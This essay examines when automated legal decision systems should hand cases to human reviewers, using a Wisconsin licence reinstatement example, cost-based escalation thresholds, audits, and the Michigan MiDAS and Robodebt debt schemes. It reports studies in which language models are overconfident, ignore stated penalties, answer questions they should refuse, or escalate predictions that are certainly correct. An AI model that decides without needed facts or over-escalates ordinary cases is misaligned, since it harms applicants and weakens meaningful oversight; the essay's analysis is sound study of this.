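# Sending cases to a human when a wrong automated decision would break the law

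## Why an automated system hands a legal decision to a person

Government offices, courts and some private companies run software that can change a person's legal position. It might seal a criminal record, accept a court filing, clear a gun sale or decide a benefits claim. Unlike software that drafts or advises, it has authority to write to a record with legal effect. Police officers, courts and employers act on the entry, whether or not anybody looked at the case first. European law makes a similar distinction. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, quoted in the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions that produce "legal effects" or affect them in a similarly significant way.

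Designers often build an automated system to escalate a case when the file is incomplete, which means the system makes no decision and passes the case to a person. The usual justification is that a wrong decision would breach a statute. But an office can also breach a statute by failing to decide in time, which weakens the case for escalating by default.

### A licence with a missing date

Imagine a licensing office whose system handles requests to reinstate driving licences. A driver asks for hers back after a suspension. The file shows when the suspension began and that she has paid the fees, but the end date is blank.

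Suppose the office follows Wisconsin's rule. Under section 343.38(3) of the Wisconsin Statutes, the department may not reinstate a driver while the suspension is in effect. Once the suspension expires, the department reinstates the driver when it receives the fees. The end date is therefore a missing fact, meaning one that the legal rule depends on but the file does not contain.

The system could grant the request, but if the suspension is still running, the office will have done what the section forbids. It could refuse, but that assumes the suspension is still running on no better evidence. Either answer is an unwarranted determination, meaning a yes or no given when a missing fact leaves the legal answer open. It is unwarranted even if the guess turns out to be right. The system could instead ask the court that ordered the suspension for the missing fact, escalate the request to a person,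 or leave it in a queue.

The driver stays off the road that day unless her request is granted. This is also the default outcome, meaning what happens if nobody decides the case. In other fields the default is the opposite, and a sale goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Whether it is cautious to "stop and wait" therefore depends on the default.

### What kind of doubt it is

An automated system might hand a case to a person because a field is blank, the rule is unclear, or the model may have misread a document. Each problem calls for a different remedy, and sending all three to the same reviewer wastes a lot of that person's time.

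Escalating a case with a missing fact helps only if the reviewer can find that fact. The reviewer who receives the driver's file does not know the end date either, and needs the time and access to get it from the court. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models and unemployment claims, defines missing information formally. Let R be the set of requirements that the law sets for a determination, and F the facts in the file. The information gap G is the set of requirements in R that F does not adequately support. A system should decide only when G is empty, and should otherwise report the case as inconclusive and name what is missing. For the driver, R contains the expiry of the suspension and the payment of the fees. F supports the payment, so G contains only the expiry.

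Their formula puts into G every requirement that the facts do not satisfy. Read literally, that includes a requirement that the file shows to have failed. But if the file gave an end date of next June, that would be enough for a refusal. The gap has to include only requirements that the file lacks the information to decide. Afane and colleagues recount that legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s handled this by keeping a separate node for each legally relevant fact and deferring when a required fact was unavailable. Translating statutes into that form by hand proved too laborious to scale.

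A case may also need a person because the rule is unclear. Under section 343.44(1g) of Wisconsin's code, a suspension continues until reinstatement, whatever term was originally specified. The code also bars reinstating anyone whose suspension remains in effect, so neither reinstatement nor the end of the suspension can come first. An official would presumably take "the expiration of the period" to mean the end of the original term, and proceed. A program that matched the words literally would never reinstate anybody, and a date from the court would not help. A person with authority to interpret the rule has to decide what it means, and one ruling can settle every case that raises the point. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) raises the question of who is entitled to make that choice for decision software, under what procedure, and how the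 public is to learn of it.

Another source of doubt is whether the model has read a document correctly. For example, the end date may be in the file, on a scanned court order, but the model reads "3 June" where the page may have "8 June". The remedy is to check the reading against the original. Calibration, the match between a system's stated probability of being correct and how often it is correct, matters here. A designer can set an escalation threshold, the probability of being correct below which the system escalates, and can calculate it from the harm each possible error would cause.

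Calibration does not solve the problem of the missing date, however. If nine in ten suspensions for this driver's offence have ended by this point, a perfectly calibrated model could report 90 per cent for her, and be right about nine such drivers in ten, without any information about when her own suspension ended. Whether an office may act on such odds depends on the statute. Afane and colleagues place the problem "upstream" of calibration, because one has to ask whether there is enough information to answer at all before asking how sure the model should be.

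### Reasons for the default

The simplest legal reason is that the statute may require a finding that the file cannot support. Another Wisconsin clause, section 344.09 (*Reinstatement of operating privilege and registration*, Wisconsin Statutes, 2023), requires the secretary to order reinstatement when "satisfied" that the reason for a suspension no longer exists. If the driver's case fell under a similar clause, a blank field would give the secretary no basis for that finding.

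In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a letter that stated a conclusion no official had reached. The taxpayer owed about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer entered some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the result, which offered to accept $839,115.43, including interest. Relying on the letter, the taxpayer borrowed money and paid. The tax office later told him he owed more interest, and two of the three judges agreed. They reasoned that a decision to waive the interest required both a conclusion and an overt act, and that the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest.

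Justice Kerr, dissenting, wrote that complex decisions made without any human mental process were fast becoming ordinary, and that an agency should not be free to disown something it had sent out in the form of a decision. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, cites the judgment as a reason to ask whether traditional doctrine still fits. The case is a limited guide because it concerned an officer with a template, the majority thought the situation unlikely to arise often, and some Australian statutes expressly let a computer program decide. Still, on the majority's reasoning, the reinstatement on the driver's record might have no legal effect if nobody ever concluded that her suspension was over.

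A statute may also give the power to decide to a particular officer. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) gives the example of a bail hearing, where Magistrate Smith is entitled to set the conditions and Joe is not, even if Joe has better judgement. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission new legislation, requires express legislative authority for a system that makes administrative decisions under an Act. According to the note, Senate committees then examine whether the software would exercise discretion and whether it would apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual judgement. Some health insurance laws are narrower and reserve only refusals for a clinician.

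The common law has an older version of this idea, under which an agent may not delegate authority without the principal's permission unless the act is purely ministerial, meaning it calls for no judgement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites this rule from private agency law and notes that it does not govern AI agents, which are not agents in the legal sense. The rule is still a fairly good analogy for the driver's case, where entering a reinstatement takes no judgement if the end date and the fees are both on file, but filling a blank field by inference does.

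Some errors also can't be undone by the time anyone notices them. *How to evolve toward agentic AI in legal settings* (Butler, 2026) reports a court technology panel's warning that software acting by itself can file documents or update records based on faulty reasoning before a person can intervene. An office can reverse a mistaken reinstatement in seconds, but the driver may already have crashed. Her honest reliance on the office's record might not protect her if a court treated the early reinstatement as void, because in Wisconsin a person can commit the offence of driving while suspended without knowing about the suspension.

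An agency must usually be able to give reasons as well. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that since February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has given people rights to receive information about significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Reasons also determine what a court can later examine. In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, Talbert (2026) describes the mandatory software that American disability examiners use. It takes them through a series of screens and produces the agency's official explanation, which judges then review, so a judge never sees a line of reasoning that the screens leave out. In the driver's case, an honest refusal letter could state only that the office does not know when her suspension ended, which explains a delay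 but is not a ground for finding that the suspension continues.

The remaining reason is institutional, and the evidence for it is indirect. It is easier to hold someone responsible for a wrong act than for a delay. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, recounts how staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants related to diversity, and adopted its answers wholesale to end more than 1,400 of them. The government argued in court that the exchange had merely provided context. The judge rejected this because the staff had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. A file that sits in a queue for months leaves no such evidence. The case does not show whether courts or the public in fact blame officials more for acting than for waiting. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes escalation less favorably, arguing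 that the software has already made the decision and the person at the end of the process is there to absorb liability for its failures.

### Delay as a statutory error

In the driver's case, stopping to wait for a person can itself break the law. The Wisconsin subsection that forbids early reinstatement also requires reinstatement once the suspension period ends and the fees are paid. If she met both conditions in May and a reviewer doesn't open her file until August, she has gone three months without the reinstatement she was legally due.

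Her legal position in those months is unclear. On one reading of the code, she regained the right to drive as soon as both conditions were met, and the office's record is false. On another, she remains suspended until the office acts, and driving before then is an offence that ordinarily carries a forfeiture of $50 to $200. On either reading, a police officer who checks the record will see her listed as suspended.

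Section 344.09 also imposes a duty to act, since the secretary "shall order" reinstatement once satisfied. The duty is weak because it never arises if the secretary doesn't open the file. Neither clause gives a number of days, so it is hard to name the date on which waiting becomes a breach. Other schemes set deadlines. Afane and colleagues describe unemployment agencies that can either rely on trained staff and miss their timeliness requirements, or automate and risk breaking rules meant to secure human judgement.

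Whether the office breaks the law by granting a licence too early or by delaying it too long depends on the same unknown date, when the driver's suspension ends. A defender of escalation therefore can't justify waiting by saying that a wrongful grant is a certain breach and delay only a possible one. Under the odds assumed earlier, nine out of ten drivers in the queue are already entitled to drive. An office might still prefer to wait because it believes one dangerous driver back on the road too early does more harm than nine late licences. That is a judgement about how serious each error is, and the fact that a wrong grant would be unlawful isn't enough to settle it.

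In the driver's case, the law requires that the date be obtained promptly. Escalation is lawful to the extent that it leads someone to obtain it. The *Tameside* duty in English law fits this case because it requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to obtain the relevant information. Huq applies the duty to officials who sign what a machine recommends.

### Where the costs fall

The review burden is the staff time, money and waiting that escalated cases involve. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) repeats a warning that an AI agent would lose much of its efficiency if it had to consult human lawyers on every legal question. Part of the burden is avoidable. Over-escalation, which means sending a person a case that could have been decided from the file, lowers the automation rate (the share of cases completed without a person's review) and puts easy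 files ahead of the driver's in the queue.

Waiting harms the applicant, and agencies do not always count that harm. It can also become permanent, because a driver who hears nothing may assume the answer is no, move away, or stop asking, and then never receive what she is owed. Wisconsin's department must promptly notify a driver of an automatic reinstatement, but it has nothing to announce when a request has merely stalled.

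Careless review is harder to see because it counts as human oversight in the statistics. People were involved in the grant terminations from start to finish. Regulators have begun to define what a reviewer must do. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) summarises Californian rules, with a compliance date of January 2027 for existing uses. Under these rules, the reviewer must be able to understand the system's output, weigh it against other relevant information, and have the authority to overturn it. A clerk who approves the driver's request without contacting the court makes the same unwarranted determination that the system avoided by referring the case.

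## How the escalation threshold is calculated, and whether language models follow it

An office can set its escalation threshold by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of a wrong decision. The calculation is short if reviewers never make mistakes and always have time, so we start with those assumptions and drop them later.

Let p be the probability that the software's decision is correct, c_w the cost of a wrong decision, and c_l the cost of the labour in a review. If the software acts on its own decision, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. If it escalates, the office pays c_l whatever the right answer turns out to be. Escalating is cheaper when

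c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

which is the same as

p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side is the threshold, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the software should escalate whenever it is less than 75 per cent likely to be right. If an error costs fifty times as much, the threshold is 98 per cent.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, as long as the software's probabilities are calibrated. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits the idea to Chow's 1970 work on the "reject option", under which a classifier answers only if its probability of being correct exceeds a threshold set by the costs. In a later approach, called learning to defer, the system must also consider how good the person who receives the rejected case is at that case,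 as well as how unsure the software is. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) cites Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) for this approach.

Different errors can have different costs. If the licensing office put a wrong grant at $2,000, a wrong refusal at $400 and a review at $40, the software would need at least a 98 per cent chance of being right to grant a licence and a 90 per cent chance to refuse one. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets penalties separately for each question in a large test of language models. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L, and a needless refusal loses C_R, so the model should answer when p is at least (L − C_R)/(1 + L). This is equivalent to the earlier rule. Compared with a correct answer, an error loses 1 + L and a needless refusal loses 1 +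 C_R, and substituting these amounts for c_w and c_l gives the same expression.

### A month of 10,000 cases

Suppose an office receives 10,000 cases a month, and each review costs $40 and each error $2,000. The threshold is then 98 per cent. The software is 99.5 per cent likely to be right on 8,000 of the cases, 97 per cent on 1,500 and 70 per cent on the other 500.

If the software decides every case, it makes about 40 errors in the large group, 45 in the middle one and 150 in the small one, which together cost $470,000. Escalating the 500 cases in the small group costs $20,000 in reviews and prevents $300,000 of errors, so the total falls to $190,000. Escalating the 1,500 in the middle group costs another $60,000 and prevents $90,000 of errors, which lowers the total to $160,000. Reviewing the remaining 8,000 would cost $320,000 and prevent only $80,000 of errors, raising the total to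 $400,000.

The cheapest policy therefore automates 80 per cent of cases. Most of the benefit comes from the first 500 reviews, and sending every case to a person is only slightly better than sending none.

These totals assume that the office knows the probabilities. If the software overstates each one by some amount, that has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of such a bias in either direction, though not necessarily equally. If this office's software is overconfident by two points, it reports 99 per cent for the middle group and decides those cases itself, which costs the office an extra $30,000 a month. If it is underconfident by two points, it reports 97.5 per cent for the 8,000 easy cases and escalates all of them, which costs an extra $240,000. Underconfidence costs more here because so many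 cases lie just above the threshold.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Now suppose reviewers decide a fraction r of their cases wrongly. Escalating a case then costs c_l for the review plus r × c_w for the errors that survive it. Both Montreuil and colleagues and DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, build the cost of consulting an expert this way, as the expert's own error plus a fee. Escalation is worthwhile when c_l + r × c_w is less than (1 − p) × c_w, so the threshold becomes

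1 − r − c_l/c_w.

If reviewers are wrong 3 per cent of the time, the office's threshold drops from 98 to 95 per cent, and the 1,500 cases in the middle group should stay with the software.

| Cases escalated | Monthly cost, perfect reviewers | Monthly cost, reviewers wrong 3% of the time | Wrong decisions, reviewers wrong 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $470,000 | $470,000 | 235 |
| Worst 500 | $190,000 | $220,000 | 100 |
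| Worst 2,000 | $160,000 | $280,000 | 100 |
| All 10,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | 300 |

If these reviewers decided every case, they would make more wrong decisions than the software would alone. On the 8,000 easy cases, the reviewers would make 240 errors, while the software makes 40.

In the formula, r is the error rate on the cases the office escalates, so an average over all of a reviewer's work can be misleading. In this office, reviewing the middle group is worth the cost only if reviewers are wrong on fewer than 1 per cent of those files, while for the worst 500 the limit is 28 per cent. If reviewers approve whatever the software proposes, r equals 1 − p, and each review costs $40 and prevents no errors. An office therefore needs to know how carefully its own staff review cases before it can set a threshold.

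The software gives the driver with the blank end date a 90 per cent chance of being eligible. That is below 98, so an office with perfect reviewers would escalate. But a reviewer who doesn't obtain the date has the same 90 per cent chance of being right, which makes r 10 per cent and lowers the threshold to 88, so under the formula the software should grant the licence. If the reviewer can get the date from the court for $15, escalating costs $55, compared with an expected error cost of $200 if the software acts. More generally, according to Montreuil and colleagues, a source of information is worth buying for a given expert when it reduces that expert's expected loss by more than its fee.

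### When reviewers cannot keep up

If the reviewers are again perfect but can handle only 1,000 cases a month, an office that escalates 2,000 adds 1,000 to its backlog every month. After a year the backlog is 12,000 cases, and a newly escalated case waits a year for review. The $160,000 calculated earlier does not account for that wait.

One way to account for lateness is to add its expected cost to the cost of a review. Suppose a third of escalated cases miss a statutory deadline and the office sets the cost of each missed deadline at $300. A review then costs $140, and the threshold falls to 93 per cent. If the office treats a late decision as being as serious as a wrong one, each percentage-point increase in the chance of lateness lowers the threshold by one percentage point.

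The office's best option within its capacity is to review the worst 500 cases and 500 of the middle 1,500, at a total cost of $180,000. One more review would cost $40 and prevent $60 of expected errors, so an extra place in the queue is worth $20, which economists call the shadow price of capacity. Adding this to the cost of a review gives $60 and a threshold of 97 per cent, the point at which the staff run out of time. Lei and colleagues justify their penalty for needless refusals in the same way, as the shadow price of a shared budget for follow-up requests. Overtime is worth paying for up to $60 a case.

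*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the rule for a queue whose length keeps changing. In its model, queries arrive one at a time. A language model produces an answer and a confidence level, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the query to a queue of experts, who are always right. The system incurs a penalty of c_e for a wrong answer, a penalty for each referral, and a further penalty for every round that each query waits in the queue.

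Referring one more query therefore adds the fee plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes. If M(b) is that sum when b queries are already waiting, the threshold is 1 − M(b)/c_e. When the experts clear every query at once, M(b) is just the fee, and the rule is the same as 1 − c_l/c_w. As the backlog grows, M(b) rises and the threshold falls, so the system accepts answers it would have referred with a shorter backlog.

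Slow experts can lower the threshold considerably. In one simulation, Saketos and colleagues set the cost of an error at 2, the referral fee at 0.25 and the holding charge at 0.1. With experts who cleared a query every round, the threshold averaged 87.5 per cent, and 99.4 per cent of final answers were correct. With experts who took five rounds per query on average, the threshold averaged 27 per cent, and only 77.1 per cent of answers were correct. Ignoring the queue was worse. On medical exam questions with equally slow experts, two rules that ignored the backlog kept the queue full about half the time, and their avoidable cost was more than 200 times that of the best queue-aware rule.

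Escalating fewer cases when the queue is long is a sensible way for a customer helpdesk to ration attention. In a public office, it faces the objection that it would treat like cases differently for reasons unrelated to their merits. If two drivers submitted identical files, one in a quiet week and one just after a holiday, a person might review only the first.

The objection has some force, but it also applies partly to a fixed threshold, because identical files wait for different lengths of time when more cases arrive than staff can review. The office with 1,000 reviews a month also has to choose 500 files from 1,500 that look equally risky. It could choose them by lottery, which would at least give each applicant the same one-in-three chance of being chosen. It could also set the threshold once a quarter, based on expected staffing, and publish it, so that the rule doesn't change daily.

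In the model of Saketos and colleagues, cases cannot be referred when the queue is full, so the system accepts the software's answer, however doubtful. For the driver with the blank date, that would be an unwarranted determination made because the staff were busy. A statute that requires a finding requires it regardless of workload. An office could therefore let the threshold move with the backlog for optional second looks, but it should keep cases with a missing fact outside that rule and accept that they will wait.

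### Errors in cases that nobody reviewed

An office learns whether the software was right about a case only if a person checks it, and people check only the escalated cases. If the software's real accuracy on the 8,000 easy cases were 97 per cent instead of 99.5, it would make 240 errors a month in that group instead of 40, and reviews of the escalated cases would not reveal the difference. Complaints would reveal only some of the errors, because people who receive something by mistake rarely appeal.

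This can mislead a system that adjusts its own threshold from experience. Saketos and colleagues tested a "greedy" version, which estimates the model's accuracy at each confidence level from the reviews completed so far and treats the estimate as the truth. If the first few reviewed answers at some level happen to be correct, the system stops referring answers at that level, so it gets no more evidence and never corrects its estimate. Over 100 runs on one set of mathematics problems, the greedy version referred between 15 and 31 per cent of queries. Its avoidable cost ranged from 11 to 10,658 and tended to be higher in runs that referred less.

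Their own algorithm instead uses a pessimistic estimate, which starts at zero accuracy for every confidence level and rises only as far as the completed reviews support. This keeps the system from ending referrals too early, but the analysis assumes that the model's accuracy at each level stays the same over time. That assumption may not hold in a public office, because courts redesign their forms and legislatures amend the rules. Once the system has stopped referring a class of cases, no one would notice a fall in accuracy there.

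To fill this gap, the office draws a random sample of automated decisions and checks each one in full. If the true error rate were 0.5 per cent, the chance of finding no errors in n audited cases would be 0.995 to the power n, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 598. So if about 600 audits find no errors, the office can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.5 per cent. At $40 each, 600 audits cost $24,000.

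Even a system with an error rate of 0.1 per cent has only a 55 per cent chance of passing this test by getting through 600 audits without an error. An office that wants to tolerate one error should plan for about 950 audits from the start, since adding cases after a bad result undermines the stated confidence. The sample also gives little information about small groups. If one county supplies 2 per cent of the cases, about 12 of the 600 will come from there, and finding no errors in 12 files doesn't rule out an error rate of 20 per cent.

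Auditors need to be more accurate than ordinary reviewers. If they wrongly mark 3 per cent of correct decisions as errors, 600 audits will produce about 18 false alarms. If they catch only half of the real errors, finding none in 600 audits supports an error rate below 1 per cent instead of below 0.5 per cent. In the driver's case, an auditor would have to ask the court when the suspension ended, because rereading the same file would repeat the software's mistake.

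Measuring accuracy close to the threshold takes even more cases. To estimate a rate near 97 per cent to within half a percentage point either way, the office would need about 4,500 audits, three times the monthly size of the middle group. Mistakes near the threshold cost little, though. With perfect reviewers, wrongly leaving a case to the software costs an expected $20 if the software is 97 per cent accurate on such cases, and $560 if it is 70 per cent accurate. Audits are therefore more useful for checking whether a group that looks safe is really far below the threshold.

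### The thresholds in language models' behaviour

A few lines of code could compare p with the threshold, but an office that uses a language model as an agent may let the model decide whether to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make that decision, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral). The main tasks came from records of real human decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether crowd-workers had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user had rated higher.

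Each trial had two turns. The model first made a prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. In most trials the researchers also gave the model an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders had approved 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700. They compared trials with different figures to see how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They then fitted a straight line to the results and took the accuracy at which the line crossed a 50 per cent escalation rate as that model's implicit threshold.

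These thresholds ranged from about 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini to over 100 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100 per cent means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its predictions even if they were certain to be right. The thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Qwen3.5-9B had a threshold of 56 per cent and a much larger model in the same family had 81 per cent, while in the GPT-5 family the smaller model had the higher threshold, at 91 per cent.

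A threshold of 53 per cent suits an office where an error costs about twice as much as a review, and 91 per cent suits a ratio of about eleven. In the 10,000-case office, the ratio is fifty. If each model's threshold were a sharp cut-off, GPT-5-mini would decide every case, costing $470,000 a month with perfect reviewers. GPT-5-nano would escalate the worst 500 cases, costing $190,000, and Llama 3.3 70B would escalate everything, costing $400,000. This comparison is rough because the real escalation rates changed gradually with accuracy and sometimes moved in the wrong direction, but none of the three models would come close to the office's best policy by default.

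The researchers also ran trials without the accuracy figure and used the escalation rates to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80 per cent, close to its actual average of 78, but it was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one for Wikipedia comments.

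The researchers then measured how often two models made the better choice when an error was four times as bad as escalating, which puts the right threshold at 75 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 62.0 per cent of trials at baseline, 63.9 per cent when told the ratio, 61.9 per cent with extended reasoning, and 78.8 per cent with both. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7 per cent at baseline to 75.8 per cent when told the ratio, 73.2 per cent with extended reasoning, and 87.1 per cent with both. Reasoning helped more when the models were told the ratio, but even GPT-5-mini with both changes chose wrongly about one time in eight.

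Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy figure from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of a review. The trained model chose correctly in 98.3 to 100 per cent of trials, including those on film ratings, which it had not seen in training. When the prompt did not supply the accuracy figure, its score on the booking and loan tasks fell to about 84 per cent. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but with an invented accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 per cent. At the cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, it was right only 48 to 68 per cent of the time.

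Training can therefore teach a model the rule, but a public office has to get the accuracy figure from elsewhere, such as reviewed cases and random audits. The experiment was also simpler than a legal decision. "Correct" meant matching what a person had recorded, the costs were known, and no legally required fact was missing, whereas one is missing in the tests that Afane and colleagues ran on unemployment claims.

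Other researchers have tested whether models respond to a threshold stated in the prompt. They commonly use a scoring rule like the one in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). At a threshold of 85 per cent, a correct answer scores 0.15, a mistake scores −0.85 and an abstention scores zero, so answering has a positive expected score only when the model is more than 85 per cent likely to be right. The paper notes that the rule gives a model a reason to abstain but no estimate of how likely it is to be right.

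*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering almost every question even when the penalties for mistakes made abstaining the better choice. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls frontier models "penalty-blind" for the same reason. Its training method, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones by a set amount, did affect when models abstained. Models trained for a single penalty did better than one model trained to adapt to different penalties, which would be inconvenient for an office where the consequences of a mistake vary from case to case.

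Moon's experiment shows that a model can abstain often without following the stated threshold. It tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75 per cent, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one point. An office whose software escalated nine cases in ten might conclude that it was applying a strict threshold, when the cause was the wording of the prompt.

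Larger and newer models have a different problem, in that more reasoning seems to make them more likely to answer questions they should recognise as unanswerable. Lei and colleagues tested 20 of these models on 15,000 questions, half of which called for a refusal, for instance because information was missing or a premise was false. With its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 76.6 per cent of the answerable questions correctly, up from 61.3 per cent without reasoning. But it refused only 62.5 per cent of the questions it should have refused, down from 78.5 per cent. The same trade-off appeared in all four models tested with reasoning on and off. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, by contrast, found reasoning useful when the model had an accuracy figure and a cost ratio to work with.

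Telling models to consider the risk of each question before answering didn't reliably help either. It raised the overall score of one model and lowered the scores of three, compared with a plain reminder that they could refuse.

It is safer to keep the threshold outside the model. Moon tried this by asking each model, in a fresh chat, whether its answer was correct, and recording the probability it gave to the option meaning "correct". Moon then adjusted that probability against cases with known answers and used code to apply the cut-off, so the share of questions answered can't rise as the threshold rises. The method did clearly better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50 per cent, but at 75 per cent the difference was too small to be sure of. When Moon adjusted the probabilities using one set of trivia questions and applied the adjustment to another, the results at 75 per cent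 were worse than abstaining every time. An office that calibrates its software on licence reinstatements shouldn't expect the same numbers to hold for benefit claims.

### The price of a breach

The $2,000 in the worked example is an assumption. An office could pick a threshold without naming such a figure, but whoever sets the threshold still puts a price on breaching the statute, perhaps without realising it. That price can be found by working the formula backwards. If a review costs $40, a threshold of 90 per cent implies that an error costs $400, a threshold of 99 per cent implies $4,000, and a threshold of 99.9 per cent implies $40,000.

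The threshold also depends on whose losses are included in the price of an error. The agency pays for reviews, while much of the harm from a wrong decision falls on the applicant or on other people. If the agency counts only the $100 it spends correcting a mistake, its threshold is 60 per cent and the software decides all 10,000 cases. The 235 errors then cost $470,000 in total, of which the agency pays $23,500.

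The threshold affects how many people receive an unlawful decision, so it is closer to a rule than to a technical setting. An agency's finance department, or the company that sells it the software, therefore seems a poor choice to set it alone. There is a good case for publishing the threshold and having someone with legal authority approve it. A legislature could also set it directly, though few legislators would want to vote on an acceptable number of wrongful suspensions.

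Lei and colleagues used language models to estimate how serious a failure on each of their questions would be. The models compared four questions at a time and picked those where a failure would have the most and least serious consequences. The researchers turned these choices into a scale of seriousness. On a sample of 1,500 questions, its ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with one from 25 human annotators. A method like this might help an agency rank its errors by seriousness, but it can't show the dollar cost of an error, and neither the models nor the annotators have the authority to decide what cost to assign to breaking a statute.

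A lawyer might object to setting the threshold by comparing costs, because the Wisconsin statute forbids reinstating a driver during a suspension and makes no exception for an office whose errors cost less than its reviews. One response is to treat a breach as infinitely costly. With perfect reviewers, the threshold then becomes 100 per cent and every uncertain case goes to a person. But a late decision can also be a breach, and if wrong and late decisions are both infinitely costly, the formula cannot produce a threshold.

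Someone who wants as few breaches as possible, whatever the cost, still needs a threshold. As c_w grows, the cost of a review stops mattering and the threshold approaches 1 − r, so the software should decide the cases where it is less likely to be wrong than the reviewer. If reviewers are wrong 3 per cent of the time, the office commits 300 breaches a month when it reviews every case and 100 when it reviews only the 500 cases the software is most likely to get wrong.

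Minimising the total still assumes that an office may accept a breach in one person's case to avoid more breaches in other people's. That assumption fails where a statute requires a finding about the individual. The driver whose reviewer never rings the court is the clearest example, because the formula favours granting her licence although nobody has found that her suspension is over. Legal standards of proof don't obviously help, because there is an old dispute in the law of evidence about whether statistics about a group can by themselves prove a fact about one member. The office should therefore follow the order that Afane and colleagues suggest, and apply the threshold only to files with no missing fact.

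In those files, the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the software has read the documents and applied the rule correctly. Clerks misread documents too, and no office checks every file until the chance of error is zero. Deciding how much checking is enough involves a price whether a person or a program reads the documents, and the objection to naming that price is much weaker for these files.

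## Benefit debts in Michigan and Australia: deciding without the missing fact

In the 2010s, software at Michigan's unemployment agency and Australia's welfare department found mismatches in people's records. Instead of escalating these cases, it demanded money without the fact that would have explained the mismatch. Michigan later reversed most of its findings, and Australia cancelled every debt based on averaged income. These cases only partly support the conclusion people often draw from them, that a human must check automated decisions.

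### Why the agencies automated

Michigan's unemployment agency had good reason to want better checks. Michigan Public (2011) reported a state audit's estimate that missed overpayments and fraud had cost taxpayers $260 million, when the recession had swamped the agency with claims. Charette writes in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency wanted to pay only people who were entitled to benefits, handle claims faster, and cut more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. It spent $44.4 million and 26 months on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which launched in October 2013.

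The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, aimed to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. The government promoted it as a way to recover A$1.7 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and affected more than 440,000 people, far too many for a small team of investigators to interview.

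### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

A MiDAS case typically began with a mismatch between the wages an employer had reported and the claimant's own account. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, due within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. If the claimant didn't answer, the agency's decision rules, called logic trees, required a finding that she had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the claimant indicated that she had not meant to give false information.

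The agency then sent notices of the finding, and the claimant had 30 days to appeal. If she didn't, MiDAS sent a letter demanding the overpaid benefits, interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If she still didn't pay, the state took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

A fraud finding required both an overpayment and an intention to deceive. The mismatch was some evidence of an overpayment but not of intent, and the court noted that MiDAS had no programming that could determine intent. Only the questionnaire could have supplied the missing fact. When the claimant didn't reply, the agency had learned nothing about her intentions, but the logic trees treated her silence as proof of fraud.

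Claimants had many innocent reasons for not answering MiDAS's questionnaires. Lawson (2018) summarised their allegations in *Cahoo v. Sas Inst. Inc*, an earlier ruling in the same dispute. They alleged that MiDAS searched six years of past claims, posted questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using, and sometimes sent no questionnaire at all.

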